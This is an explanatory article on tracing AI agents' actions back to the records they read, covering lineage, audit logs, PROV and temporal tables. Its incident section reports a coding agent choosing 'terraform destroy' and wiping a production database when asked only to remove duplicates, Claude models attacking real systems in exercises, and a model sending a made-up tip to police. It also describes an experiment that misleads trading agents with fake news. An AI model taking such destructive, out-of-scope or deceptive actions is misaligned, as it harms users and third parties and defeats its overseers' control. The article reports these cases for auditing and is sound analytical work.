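# Data lineage and the auditing of AI agents' decisions

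## What does it mean to trace an agent's action to the records behind it?

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions through tools, with little or no human approval of each step. Companies connect these agents to their operational data, the live records an organisation runs on, such as stock counts, account balances, system configurations and internal documentation. The agent reads some of those records, then orders goods, moves money or changes a setting. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys trading agents that read market data, decide how much to buy and place the orders themselves, some with real money.

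When an agent's action turns out badly, an auditor has to work out why it happened. This requires auditability, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines as the ability of authorised parties to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during a run and after it. Operational data makes this hard because other programs, people and agents keep overwriting the records that the agent read. By the time the auditor looks, the database may hold different data from what the agent acted on.

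### A stock count that was wrong for twenty minutes

In a hypothetical case, a warehouse holds 1,200 pieces of a part, packed in 12 boxes of 100. At 09:10 a faulty program that copies data between systems writes the stock count as 12, the number of boxes, into a field meant for pieces. At 09:14 a purchasing agent with a target of 1,200 pieces reads 12 and orders the difference, 1,188. At 09:30 a correction writes 1,200 into the field. A month later an auditor sees 1,200 pieces in stock, which matches the target, and an order for 1,188 more that nobody can explain.

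The agent's arithmetic was right. Whoever corrected the count at 09:30 was also right to do so, but the same write removed the evidence from the live record.

A record version is the contents of a record between one write and the next, so the version holding 12 existed for twenty minutes. An upstream record is any record whose contents reached the agent, either directly or through other records computed from it. The stock count is upstream of the order. The warehouse's tally of boxes is also upstream, because the job took its 12 from there, even though the agent never opened the tally.

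A record can influence an agent's action indirectly, through a long series of steps. In a fictional case used by Ren and colleagues, a trading agent receives an altered headline about the chipmaker NVIDIA on Day 1 and stores the belief that the company's outlook is positive. It buys 2,000 shares on Day 3 and another 1,000 on Day 5, and a loss prompts a review on Day 9. The Day 5 purchase traces back to the headline even if the agent consulted only its own memory that day.

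### Lineage, logs and traces

Data lineage is a record of the sources a piece of data came from and the steps that processed it. Researchers often call this provenance, though some use that word more broadly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) uses "lineage" for sources, transformations and destinations, and "provenance" for a wider record that also covers ownership, authority and legal rights. The wider sense matters much more for text that companies use to train models than for a stock count.

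An audit log is a time-stamped list of events that an organisation keeps for later checking. According to Sadalage and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Making Your Data Ready for Agentic AI*, such logs usually record which tables a program queried, when, and under which service account (a login that belongs to a program rather than a person). The entries are in chronological order. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Agent Traces to Trust* that such a log often doesn't show explicitly which events influenced others.

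An agent trace records the steps of one agent run: prompts, model responses, tool calls, tool results and memory reads. Sadalage and Chandrasekaran give the example of a bank's agent that approves a $2.4 million letter of credit in about 30 seconds. The trace has one entry each for the customer identity check, the sanctions list, the credit terms and, last, the approval. Each entry includes its result.

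Lineage, then, follows data, a log lists events, and a trace follows one run. In the stock case they would typically divide up like this:

| | What it would contain | What it would usually lack |
|---|---|---|
| Data lineage | Box tally, then the 09:10 job, then the stock field | The purchasing run, and often the value 12 itself |
| Audit log | A write at 09:10, a read at 09:14, a write at 09:30 | Any link between the read and the order |
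| Agent trace | Target of 1,200, stock lookup returning 12, order for 1,188 | Where the 12 came from, and that it was wrong |

The vocabulary is not settled. Sadalage and Chandrasekaran use "agentic lineage" for a trace that includes the agent's reasons, and Darapaneni and colleagues use "decision–action lineage" for the whole chain from source data to the action and its effects. Both terms extend "lineage" to cover the agent's run. The narrower sense has a practical advantage because different teams usually own the database, the data pipelines and the agent, and each team's software produces its own history. Those histories can be joined only if they identify the same version of the same record. For example, a trace that contains "12" cannot yet be matched to a lineage graph that contains "stock field".

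### Four questions for the auditor

The auditor works backwards from the order and first has to establish what the agent read. It could have been the stock count, the target, a supplier's price list, a list of open orders or a note in the agent's own memory. Suppose the audit log lists the records the agent read, and the stock field is among them. The auditor opens the field and finds 1,200. That count would justify ordering nothing, so knowing that the agent read it has, if anything, made the order harder to explain.

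The auditor needs to know which version of the field the agent read. The field held 12 from 09:10 to 09:30 and 1,200 afterwards, so a log that gives only the date of the read doesn't show which value the agent received. Even an exact time can mislead, because programs often read from a cache, a stored copy that lags behind the original. If the agent's cache was ten minutes old at 09:14, the agent would have received whatever the field held at 09:04. The best evidence is the value itself, if the tracing software copied it at the moment of reading.

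Suppose it did, and the value was 12. The number alone doesn't show where that version came from. A clerk could have mistyped it, a scanner could have failed, or the warehouse could really have had only 12 pieces left, in which case the agent did what its owners wanted. Only the history of the write traces the value to the 09:10 job, which counted boxes as pieces. That history also gives auditors reason to look further, since the job may well have miscounted other parts, and other agents may have bought parts based on those counts.

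An auditor still has to establish whether the false record changed the action, because an agent can read a false record and do what it would have done anyway. The purchasing agent, for example, might also have read an instruction to buy 1,188 pieces before a price rise. Here the quantity points to the false record, because 1,200 minus 12 is 1,188, but most decisions contain no such clue. Ren and colleagues report an experiment called AutoRedTrader, which generated fake financial news and refined it based on a trading agent's reactions. Of the fake items, 69% reached the agent's decision and 26.7% changed the trade. If both figures are shares of the same total, about six in ten of the items that reached a decision did not change the trade. In those cases, an auditor who stopped after finding that the agent had read a false item would have wrongly blamed that item for the trade.

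Conversely, the team that owns the faulty job may find its bug and list every count the job corrupted without knowing that an agent bought anything.

Other authors have drawn up comparable lists. Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *PROV-AGENT*, who built a tracking system for agents in scientific computing, want to know:

- what specific input led an agent to a decision;
- how the decision influenced the rest of the workflow;
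- which later outputs an interaction with the agent affected;
- where erroneous data originated, and how it spread.

The first of these does not separate the data that was read from the data that caused the action, and none of them covers versions. The lack of versions matters less in their setting because their test case is a metal 3D printer whose sensors produce a separate data object for every printed layer, whereas each write to a stock table overwrites the last one. *Auditable Agents* (2026) proposes an "Auditability Card" of six questions that any paper or framework about agents should answer, and the sixth concerns what happens when the assumptions behind the logging fail. The four questions above have the same weakness, since each answer is only as reliable as the record it is based on.

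Ren and colleagues set a simple test: from the records alone, can a reviewer reconstruct a single decision? They looked in the research on trading agents for five elements:

- time-stamped inputs;
- the agent's reasoning;
- a link from the order to its intent;
- the model version and configuration;
- any human intervention.

No study recorded all five, and the closest recorded three. These are research systems, and a bank's own deployment may keep more.

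### The same morning in PROV

The standard vocabulary for writing such histories down comes from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the body that sets technical standards for the web. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines a data model with three core types:

- An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a web page or a car.
- An *activity* occurs over a period of time and acts upon or with entities.
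- An *agent* bears some form of responsibility for an activity, for the existence of an entity, or for what another agent does.

Relations connect the types. An activity *used* an entity, an entity *wasGeneratedBy* an activity, and an activity *wasAssociatedWith* an agent.

To draw the stock case, one first has to decide what counts as an entity. "The stock count" will not do, because its contents change, and W3C concedes that the provenance of a changing thing is hard to express precisely. The way out, which W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) explains with an edited web page, is to treat each version as an entity of its own and to link every version to the page in general. The morning then looks like this:

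- The 09:10 count (12) *wasGeneratedBy* the copying run. That run *used* the warehouse's box tally and *wasAssociatedWith* the job's software.
- The purchasing run *used* the 09:10 count and the target of 1,200, and *wasAssociatedWith* the purchasing agent.
- The order for 1,188 *wasGeneratedBy* the purchasing run.
- The 09:30 count (1,200) *wasGeneratedBy* the correction, which *wasAssociatedWith* whoever made it. The 09:10 count *wasInvalidatedBy* the same correction, PROV's term for the end of an entity's life.

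The arrows in this graph point from later things to earlier ones, so the auditor can start at the order and follow them back to the purchasing run, the 09:10 count, the copying run and the box tally. The 09:30 count, which is the only version in the live database, is not on that path because it had no part in the order.

The word "agent" has a broader meaning in PROV than in AI. A PROV agent can be a person, an organisation, any running software or, according to the Primer, even an inanimate object. The faulty job's software, the purchasing program with an AI model inside it and the clerk who typed the correction are therefore all agents in the same sense. Souza and colleagues add a subclass, AIAgent, to the standard to distinguish AI agents from the others.

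PROV can record answers to the first three audit questions but does not require them. For example, a statement that the purchasing run used something at 09:14 is valid PROV even if it names no entity. By design, PROV does not fully answer the fourth question. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes paint that never reaches the canvas. The activity used the paint and generated the painting, but nobody would normally say that the painting derives from that paint. Derivation also requires some influence, and the standard does not specify how to establish it. Wang and colleagues add a separate relation for agents, "depend-on", which an auditor cannot simply read off a log and has to infer, for instance by running the agent again without the record.

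In the Primer's worked example, a blogger named Betty suspects an error in a newspaper's chart of crime figures. She traces the steps that produced the chart and finds nothing wrong with them, then opens the underlying government dataset and sees that it lacks the data for one zip code. The agency then issues a corrected dataset as a new version. Betty found the fault because she looked before the correction. The auditor in the stock case arrives a month after the correction, and a PROV record can name the version that held 12 without preserving its contents.

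### One number, three defects

The 12 in the stock field was corrupted, meaning it was never the correct value for that field. An attacker could equally have caused this. But two quite different defects could also have led the agent to read the same number and place the same order.

A stale record was once true but no longer is. Suppose the warehouse held 12 pieces on Friday, a delivery of 1,188 came in on Saturday, and the agent read Friday's copy on Monday. Sadalage and Chandrasekaran give a sales example in which a company raises a price from $49.99 to $59.99, but the agent's data source has not refreshed, so the agent quotes the old price and the company loses $10 on every unit it sells.

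A record can also be true and still wrong for the task. Suppose the database has a separate field for boxes, which correctly holds 12, and the agent reads that number as a count of pieces. Darapaneni and colleagues define data quality as fitness for a stated use, and by that definition the box count is good data for a forklift driver but bad data for this agent.

Checks that catch one defect can miss the others. Sadalage and Chandrasekaran recommend machine-enforced rules on the data that agents see, and their example rule for prices requires a value above zero and a successful load within the last 24 hours. A similar rule for stock counts would block the count left over from Friday when the agent read it on Monday, but it would pass the 09:10 count, which was four minutes old and above zero. Comparing systems may not help either, because, as Darapaneni and colleagues observe, every system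 can hold the same corrupted value. If the job had also written 12 to the finance system, the two systems would have matched. The box count would pass any test of the record itself, because the mistake was in the choice of field.

The remedy depends on the cause. For a stale count, the auditor examines whatever should have refreshed the copy; for a corrupted one, the job that wrote it; and for the box count, the agent's run, where a vague description of the field may have misled the agent. The agent trace could show the same stock value, 12, and the same order in all three cases. To tell them apart, the auditor needs the record's history and sometimes also the number of pieces on the shelves that morning, which the database may never have held.

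## What have investigations found when automated systems acted on bad records?

Companies seldom publish the history of a record that caused harm, so the well-documented incidents are a mixed group. In one, an AI agent deleted a live database, and in another, an engineer followed bad advice from an AI tool. The two fullest accounts describe outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, and at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for other companies' websites. Engineers at both companies explained step by step how a bad record moved through their systems. Both outages involved conventional automation, meaning programs that follow fixed rules, and no AI agents.

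### A correct file used for the wrong job

On the night of 26 February 2026, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code deleted the course platform of DataTalks.Club, an online community that teaches data engineering. It also deleted two and a half years of students' homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Alexey Grigorev, the engineer who looks after the platform, described the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, a post in his newsletter alexeyondata.

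The agent was working with Terraform, a tool that builds cloud infrastructure from configuration files. The record at fault was Terraform's state file, which lists what Terraform has built, with the identifier of each server or database in the cloud account. The command `terraform plan` compares the configuration with the state file and shows what Terraform would have to create or change. `terraform apply` makes those changes, and `terraform destroy` deletes everything listed in the state file.

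Grigorev wanted to move a second website to AWS. To save $5 to $10 a month he added it to the Terraform setup that already ran the course platform, although Claude advised him to keep the two apart. He had also recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. The evening went like this:

- At about 10 pm Claude Code ran `terraform plan` and then `terraform apply`. With no state file to consult, Terraform treated the course platform as if it did not exist and started building everything again.
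- Grigorev saw a suspiciously long list of new resources and cancelled the command. By then Terraform had created some duplicates.
- He told the agent to identify the duplicates with AWS's own command-line tool and to delete only those.
- While it worked, he copied the Terraform folder from his old computer, state file included, and pointed the agent to the archive so that it could compare the two sets of resources.
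- The agent unpacked the archive, and the older state file replaced the current one. Grigorev did not notice.
- The agent announced that it would switch to `terraform destroy`, which it described as cleaner and simpler. This seemed logical to Grigorev, who let it run.
- At about 11 pm the command removed the database, the private network, the load balancers and the rest of the live system.

Grigorev checked the platform and found it down. He opened the AWS console, saw that the infrastructure was gone, and asked Claude about the database. Claude confirmed that it had been deleted. He does not explain how he then worked out that the state files had been swapped.

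The older file that replaced the newer one correctly listed the course platform, while the newer file, left over from the cancelled `apply`, listed the duplicates. The older file's age did not cause the harm. If it had been so out of date that it omitted the database, the database would have survived. Terraform had needed this same file an hour earlier and did not have it. Among the three defects in the stock case, the nearest match is the box count, a true record that was wrong for the task. The older file would have passed an accuracy check.

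Grigorev's account is enough to answer the first three audit questions. The command read the state file, and the version it read was an older one from the archive on his old computer. For the damage itself, the answer to the fourth question follows from how the command works. `terraform destroy` deletes whatever the state file lists, so with the newer file it would have deleted only duplicates. Claude's choice of command is harder to explain. The reason Claude gave was that Terraform had created the resources, but this was true of both the duplicates and the course platform, so it doesn't show which of them Claude expected to delete. A full agent trace might show whether Claude had looked at the new state file before it ran the command, but Grigorev published only a few lines of the session.

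People who know every step from record to action can still disagree about which one caused the loss. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, Nolan (2026) traces it to the small setup mistake on the new laptop. Grigorev blames himself for delegating destructive commands to the agent and for relying on backups he had never fully tested. One could also blame the decision to run two websites from one Terraform setup. Grigorev sensibly addressed several of these causes. He moved the state file to shared storage, so that every computer works from the same one, and now runs all Terraform commands himself.

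The command also deleted the automatic backups. AWS's list of database events still listed the backup made at 2 am that day, but when Grigorev clicked on it, nothing opened. AWS's support staff eventually found a copy that he could not see from his own account. They restored it 24 hours after the deletion, including 1,943,200 rows in one table.

### Advice from an outdated wiki

Amazon's retail site had a series of outages in early March 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, counts four serious ones in one week, including a six-hour failure during which shoppers could not check out or see account details and prices. On 10 March, the company's retail technology managers reviewed recent outages at their weekly operations meeting.

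Shortly afterwards, Amazon published a statement saying that in one of the incidents, an engineer had acted on inaccurate advice that an AI tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. Assuming the page was correct when written, the defect was that it had become out of date. The AI tool did not act on its own, since an engineer acted on its advice, but the wiki was still an upstream record because its contents reached the engineer through the tool.

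Amazon wrote the statement as a rebuttal. Reporters had seen a briefing note for the meeting and quoted it in the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. The two accounts differ on several points:

| | Amazon's statement | The briefing note, as the Financial Times reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Period | A few separate outages over about a week | A "trend of incidents" over recent months |
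| Role of AI | One incident involved an AI tool; none involved AI-written code | "Gen-AI assisted changes" were among the features of the trend |
| Cause | A user error, which Amazon's systems allowed to have too wide an effect | Contributing factors included new uses of generative AI without fully established safeguards |
| Approval rules | No new requirements for engineers who use AI tools | Senior engineers must sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues |

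Roytburg reports that the reference to AI was removed from the document before the meeting and that the Financial Times saw both versions. Nolan credits CNBC with reporting the deletion. Amazon points out that the Financial Times corrected some of its initial claims.

The accounts may conflict partly because they differ in scope, and each could be accurate for its own period. The note covered months and did not specify which incidents the meeting would discuss, while Amazon's response covered one week.

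The sharper disagreement is over Amazon's claim that the cause of the wiki incident was "unrelated to AI". By Amazon's account, a tool gave advice based on an outdated wiki, an engineer followed it, and safeguards failed to contain the result. Amazon attributes the incident to the engineer's action and the failed safeguards. It has a reasonable case, since an engineer who read the old page unaided could have made the same mistake, and a well-built system limits what one mistake can do. But someone who opens a wiki page can often see when it was last edited, and a tool's advice may not include that date. If it didn't in this case, the tool made the outdated page more dangerous.

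Outsiders cannot settle this, because Amazon has not published:

- which of the outages it was;
- what the wiki said, and when it stopped being true;
- whether the tool repeated the wiki faithfully or inferred something that was never there;
- what the engineer would have done without the advice.

The third item affects which remedy was needed. If the tool repeated the text faithfully, Amazon needed to correct the wiki. But the tool might have drawn a false conclusion from the text, in which case it might do so again even with a corrected wiki. Amazon reports only that it "addressed the issue" and updated internal guidance.

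Amazon answers the first audit question only in part, since it names a wiki but not the page. Its answer to the second is one word, "outdated". It does not answer the third, so nobody outside the company knows who wrote the text or why it went uncorrected. It answers the fourth but has published no evidence to support that answer.

Roytburg quotes Amazon's statement as attributing the inferred advice to "an agent", but the wording on Amazon's current page is "an AI tool". Either Roytburg misquoted the page or Amazon edited it after she read it, and it's unclear from the current page which happened.

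### A freshness check that had itself gone stale

Late on 19 October 2025, services in AWS's Northern Virginia region began to fail, and they did not fully recover for more than fourteen hours. The failures started with DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia*, the fault was in the automation that maintains DynamoDB's entries in the Domain Name System (DNS). DNS is the directory that programs use to translate a service's name into the numerical addresses of its machines.

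AWS had split this automation into two parts. A program called the DNS Planner monitors the machines that distribute incoming traffic and regularly writes a plan listing which machines each DNS entry should point to and how much traffic each machine should get. Programs called DNS Enactors pick up the plans and write them into DNS. AWS runs three independent Enactors for resilience. Before an Enactor applies a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. It then works through the entries one at a time and retries whenever another Enactor is updating the same entry.

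On the night of the outage one Enactor was unusually slow. In the table, "the entry" is DynamoDB's main DNS entry for the region.

| Step | Slow Enactor | Second Enactor | Contents of the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirms that its plan is newer than the last one applied | | A working plan |
| 2 | Gets stuck retrying other entries | Picks up a much newer plan and applies it everywhere | The newest plan |
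| 3 | Reaches the entry and writes its old plan | Starts a clean-up of outdated plans | The old plan |
| 4 | | Deletes the old plan, which is now in use | Nothing |

Every machine address disappeared from the entry at once, so programs that looked up DynamoDB could no longer find it. Losing the active plan also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying a new one, so engineers had to intervene manually.

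Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which of two processes acts first. Each step was correct by its own rule, since the slow Enactor's plan was newer than its predecessor when the Enactor checked, and the old plan was many generations behind when the clean-up ran. But the check's result was itself a record, and it was no longer true by the time the Enactor relied on it. The outage combined two of the defects from the stock case. The old plan was stale, and the empty entry that the clean-up left was corrupted, because it was never a correct address for anything.

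A record can also change between an AI agent's check and its action. The purchasing agent might confirm that a stock count is fresh, spend forty minutes comparing suppliers, and then order based on that count. The 24-hour rule that Sadalage and Chandrasekaran recommend for prices wouldn't catch a change during those forty minutes, because it tests the record only when the agent reads it. The system has to repeat the check at the moment of writing. In AWS's case, the slow Enactor would then have found the newer plan and could have stopped.

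The timeline, in Pacific time, shows how quickly AWS located the bad record:

- 11:48 pm: DynamoDB's entry becomes empty and connections fail.
- 12:38 am: engineers identify DynamoDB's DNS state as the source.
- 1:15 am: temporary fixes restore some internal services and repair important internal tools.
- 2:25 am: engineers finish restoring the DNS information.
- 2:40 am: the last cached copies of the old DNS answers expire, and customers can connect again.

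AWS took fifty minutes to find the empty entry. It does not report how long it took to discover why the entry was empty, which was probably harder. The clean-up had deleted the plan that caused the damage, so an engineer could not have found that plan in the live system. The sequence of events in the post-mortem must come from logs or saved copies, which AWS does not describe.

In the post-mortem, AWS answers all four audit questions in outline. It identifies the record (a DNS plan), its version (one many generations old), its origin (the Planner, by way of the slow Enactor) and its effect. The account of the effect is convincing because the programs follow fixed rules, so the overwrite and then the deletion had to leave the entry empty. AWS reports that the Enactor suffered unusually high delays but does not explain what caused them.

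Bad health readings caused further trouble the next morning. AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic over many servers, test each server's health and stop using any that fail. Because of a backlog left by the first failure, some new servers entered service before they had received their network settings, so they failed the tests even though the machines were healthy. The automation removed them from DNS, put them back when they passed the next test, and in some cases shifted traffic away from an entire zone. At 9:36 am engineers switched off the automatic failover, which brought the healthy servers back into use.

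A smaller failure on the same night had a similar cause. AWS had designed its support site to bypass an internal source of account information if that source stopped responding. The source instead returned invalid data, which the bypass did not cover, and the site shut out legitimate customers trying to open support cases.

### A configuration file that alternated between good and bad

On 18 November 2025, visitors to many websites saw error pages for about three hours. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed post-mortem the same day and traced the fault to a configuration file for Bot Management, a product that estimates whether each request to a website comes from a person or a program. A machine-learning model makes the estimate, and the file lists the traits, or "features", that the model uses. Cloudflare regenerates the file every five minutes and sends it to all the machines in its network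 so the model can keep up with new kinds of bot.

At 11:05 UTC Cloudflare changed the permissions on the database that produces the file, letting accounts see the details of some underlying tables that they could already use. The program that generates the file queried the database for a table's columns without specifying which database the table was in. This made no difference until the permissions changed, when the query also returned the columns of the underlying copies and the file filled up with duplicate rows.

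Cloudflare's web traffic software had a fixed limit of 200 features and crashed on any file that exceeded it. The company's figures for the file's size are not quite consistent. It normally uses about 60 features and describes the bad file as twice the usual size, which would be about 120. To exceed 200, the file must have more than tripled, or the figure of 60 must leave out some of its rows.

The feature file was clearly corrupted, because a correct feature list would never be full of duplicates. But the data the database returned was entirely accurate, and more complete than before the permission change. The error was an old assumption, built into the query, that only one set of tables would ever be visible.

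Cloudflare was updating the database cluster one part at a time. Every five minutes, the query ran on some part of the cluster and produced a bad file if that part already had the new permissions, or a good file if it didn't. Each file spread rapidly across the network, so Cloudflare's systems would fail, recover when a good file arrived, and fail again.

The intermittent failures misled the engineers because a bad configuration normally keeps things broken until someone fixes it, whereas an attack can come in waves. The team suspected a very large denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a network with traffic. Cloudflare's public status page, which is hosted entirely outside its own network, went down at the same time by coincidence, so some staff concluded that an attacker was targeting both. Once every part of the cluster had the new permissions, every file was bad and the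 failures became continuous.

The most visible early symptom also led engineers away from the cause. Automated tests detected a problem at 11:31, and from 11:32 to 13:05 engineers investigated errors in Workers KV, a storage service that depends on the failing software. By 13:37 they were confident that the Bot Management file was the trigger. At 14:24 they stopped the production of new files and tested an older one, and at 14:30 they sent a good file to the whole network. The last affected services recovered at 17:06.

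Of the audit questions, the one the engineers faced was about versions. If the five-minute schedule held, the network went through about 35 versions of the file between 11:28 and 14:24, and for part of that time some were good. Anyone who opened the file during a good interval would have found nothing wrong, much as the auditor in the stock case finds 1,200 pieces. To see the pattern, an engineer would have had to match the times of the failures to versions of the file, and then answer the lineage question of which part of the cluster had produced each version.

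Outsiders could see much less. The monitoring company ThousandEyes (2025) observed failures from about 11:30 and could tell from the type of error that Cloudflare's servers were failing to process requests and that network connections were not the problem. It relied on Cloudflare's review for the cause. The published start times also vary slightly. Cloudflare's post-mortem gives 11:20 in the text and 11:28 in the timeline at the end.

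Cloudflare's account is the most complete of the four. It identifies the file, distinguishes good versions from bad ones, and traces the bad ones back through the query to the permission change. It also addresses the fourth question with something close to an experiment. Engineers restored an older version of the file, which they could do only because one still existed, and the software recovered. This is strong evidence that the bad file caused the failure.

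During the outage, some customers were still on an older version of Cloudflare's traffic software, which did not crash on the bad file but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who had set rules to block bots would have turned away large numbers of real visitors. Nothing in their logs would have looked wrong, because each blocked request had a score of zero and the rule was meant to block such requests. Only Cloudflare could connect that zero to a permission change in its own database. The owner of an AI agent that uses another company's data would be in a similar position, with an accurate trace of the agent's decision but no way to trace the input further back.

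### An AI agent that was told it was in a simulation

False inputs can come from sources other than a database. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises, all built by the same partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet.

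Here the bad record was part of the agent's instructions. It was corrupted in the same sense as the 09:10 stock count, because it was never true during the exercise. Anthropic could answer the first three audit questions because it had transcripts of the runs, which show what the model was told, and could trace the falsehood to the faulty setup.

On the fourth question, the false statement in Claude's instructions is a plausible but quite possibly incomplete explanation for its attack on real systems. To test whether Claude attacked because it believed the systems were simulated, Anthropic altered a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. The false statement may therefore have mattered less than the sequence of events suggests. The test is thin evidence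 for a general conclusion, because making it clearer partway through a run that the setting is real is not the same as telling the model the truth from the start. At Cloudflare, by contrast, changing the suspect record brought immediate recovery.

### How long discovery takes

Outages attract attention quickly. Cloudflare's tests raised an alarm within minutes, and Grigorev discovered his loss the same night. An agent's action that breaks nothing can go unnoticed for much longer, while other programs keep overwriting the records it was based on.

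One of the four break-ins happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not identify it until August. The company had already found the other three by searching about 141,000 transcripts from runs in which it thought Claude might have had internet access. That search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access and contained the evidence of the January break-in. Anthropic came across them while gathering material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no further cases of similar severity.

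On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a made-up tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police through a police website. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The company discovered the false tip on 28 September, after 72 days, and told the police on 7 October, after 81 days, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic included the case in its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) two days after telling the police.

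The police had missed the tip because their website marked it as spam and never forwarded it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes how they found it in the site's records once they knew what to look for. Anthropic could still quote the text its model had written. Both records were of a kind that programs store once and do not change. By contrast, a stock count that changes ten times a day would have gone through about 800 versions in those 81 days.

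## What is left of a record after it is overwritten?

Most of those 800 stock counts would be gone after 81 days, because an ordinary database keeps an overwritten version only while a running program might still need it. To look further back, an organisation has to choose a way of keeping old versions before anything goes wrong. Whether the auditor can still find the 12 in the stock case depends on that choice.

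### What an update does to the old contents

A database doesn't usually erase the old contents during an update, because other programs may still be reading them. Suppose a report is adding up the stock of every part when the 09:30 correction arrives. If the report took some counts from before the correction and others from after it, the total might be wrong for both moments. Many databases avoid this with multiversion concurrency control (MVCC), which keeps both versions for a while so that the report can keep reading the older one. According to *MVCC and VACUUM* (2017), a database can either save the old version elsewhere and put the new one in its place, or leave the old version where it is and write the new one elsewhere.

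Oracle and MySQL save the old version of a row in a separate undo area, according to Percona, a company that supports open-source databases. This area has limited space, and an Oracle query fails with the error "snapshot too old" if it needs a version that Oracle has already discarded.

PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, leaves the old version in the table. At 09:30 it would write a new row version containing 1,200 and mark the one containing 12 as out of date. According to PostgreSQL's *Routine Vacuuming*, a process called VACUUM removes the old version and frees its space once no running transaction (a group of reads and writes that the database treats as one unit) could still need it. Automatic vacuuming depends on how much a table has changed, not on a fixed schedule, and some very busy installations vacuum their busiest tables every few minutes. PostgreSQL can also remove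 old versions before any vacuum runs, as *Postgres dead tuple space reused without vacuum* demonstrates.

The 12 might therefore stay on disk for seconds or for weeks, but an ordinary query made after the correction returns only 1,200. An administrator would need luck and low-level tools to find the old value. Restoring a backup from before 09:14 and replaying the database's saved log up to that minute is more dependable, but it works only if someone kept both.

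The surviving row still carries the number of the transaction that created it, which PostgreSQL preserves for "possible forensic use". If administrators have switched on commit timestamps, PostgreSQL can also report when that transaction committed, by default for roughly the last 200 million transactions. The auditor could then establish that the 1,200 in the stock field dates from 09:30 and that the agent must have read another version at 09:14, but not what that version contained.

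### Tables that keep their own history

In 2011 the standard for SQL, the language that most databases use for queries, gained system-versioned tables, which save every overwritten row automatically. Microsoft's *Temporal tables* explains how its SQL Server database does this with a pair of tables. The current table holds the live rows and the history table holds the old ones. Every row has two extra columns for the start and end of the period in which it was current. If someone had entered the morning's first stock count at 07:00, the two tables would contain:

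| Table | Count | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 1,200 | 07:00 | 09:10 |
| History | 12 | 09:10 | 09:30 |
| Current | 1,200 | 09:30 | 31 December 9999 |

The date in 9999 marks a row that is still current. An "as of 09:14" query searches both tables for the row whose start is at or before 09:14 and whose end is after 09:14. It returns 12, which explains the order for 1,188.

MariaDB, another open-source database, keeps old rows in the same table as current ones by default. Deleting a row only sets its end time, according to Modern SQL's *What's New in MariaDB 10.3* (2018). The article adds that the SQL standard doesn't define how a database should store old versions or how long it should keep them.

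A system-versioned table does not record reads, so the auditor still needs a log or trace to show that the agent read the field. The table also does not identify the program that wrote the value 12, unless it has a column for that, and it has no history from before someone switched the feature on.

PostgreSQL has no built-in equivalent. Its users can write triggers, small programs that the database runs on every write, or install an extension. The PostgreSQL wiki's *Temporal Extensions* lists one that recreates the standard's behaviour, but notes that the project has very little activity.

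### What the database held and what the shelf held

The "as of 09:14" query returned 12, but the shelf held 1,200 pieces at that time. The 1,200 belongs to valid time, which is when a fact was true in the world, and the 12 belongs to transaction time, which is when the database contained it. PostgreSQL's *Temporal Tables* calls these "application time" and "system time", as the SQL standard does, and *Temporal Databases* (2019), a set of slides from the PostgreSQL conference PGCon, lists five competing pairs of names.

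System-versioned tables record only transaction time. In the history above, the count falls from 1,200 to 12 and then returns to 1,200. The history would look the same if a customer had collected 1,188 pieces at 09:10 and a delivery of 1,188 had arrived at 09:30. In that case, the agent would have read a correct count and placed a reasonable order.

A table with only valid time has the opposite problem. After the correction, it would correctly show 1,200 pieces on the shelf for the whole morning, but nothing in it would explain the order.

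A bitemporal table records both times. If the correction at 09:30 applies to the stock from 09:10 onwards, the table ends up with four rows:

| Count | True from | True until | In the database from | In the database until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 07:00 | no end | 07:00 | 09:10 |
| 1,200 | 07:00 | 09:10 | 09:10 | no end |
| 12 | 09:10 | no end | 09:10 | 09:30 |
| 1,200 | 09:10 | no end | 09:30 | no end |

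The auditor can now look up how many pieces there were at 09:14, according to either what the database held at that time or what it holds today. Only the third row fits both times in the first lookup, so the answer is 12, which is what the agent could have known. The second lookup returns the fourth row's 1,200, the best current account of what was on the shelf.

Comparing these two answers also helps to distinguish a corrupted count from a stale or misread one. If the count was corrupted, the answers differ because someone later changed the database's record of 09:14. If the agent read Friday's copy on Monday, both queries about Monday return 1,200, but the agent's 12 matches the count on Friday, so the auditor should look for an old copy. If the agent mistook the number of boxes for the number of pieces, both queries on the box field return 12, which suggests that the record was correct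 and the agent misread it.

This depends on how people enter corrections. The database sets transaction time, but a person or program supplies valid time as a claim about when something was true. If a clerk enters 1,200 as true from 09:30 instead of from 09:10, the table will still show 12 pieces on the shelf for those twenty minutes, and both queries will return the same wrong number.

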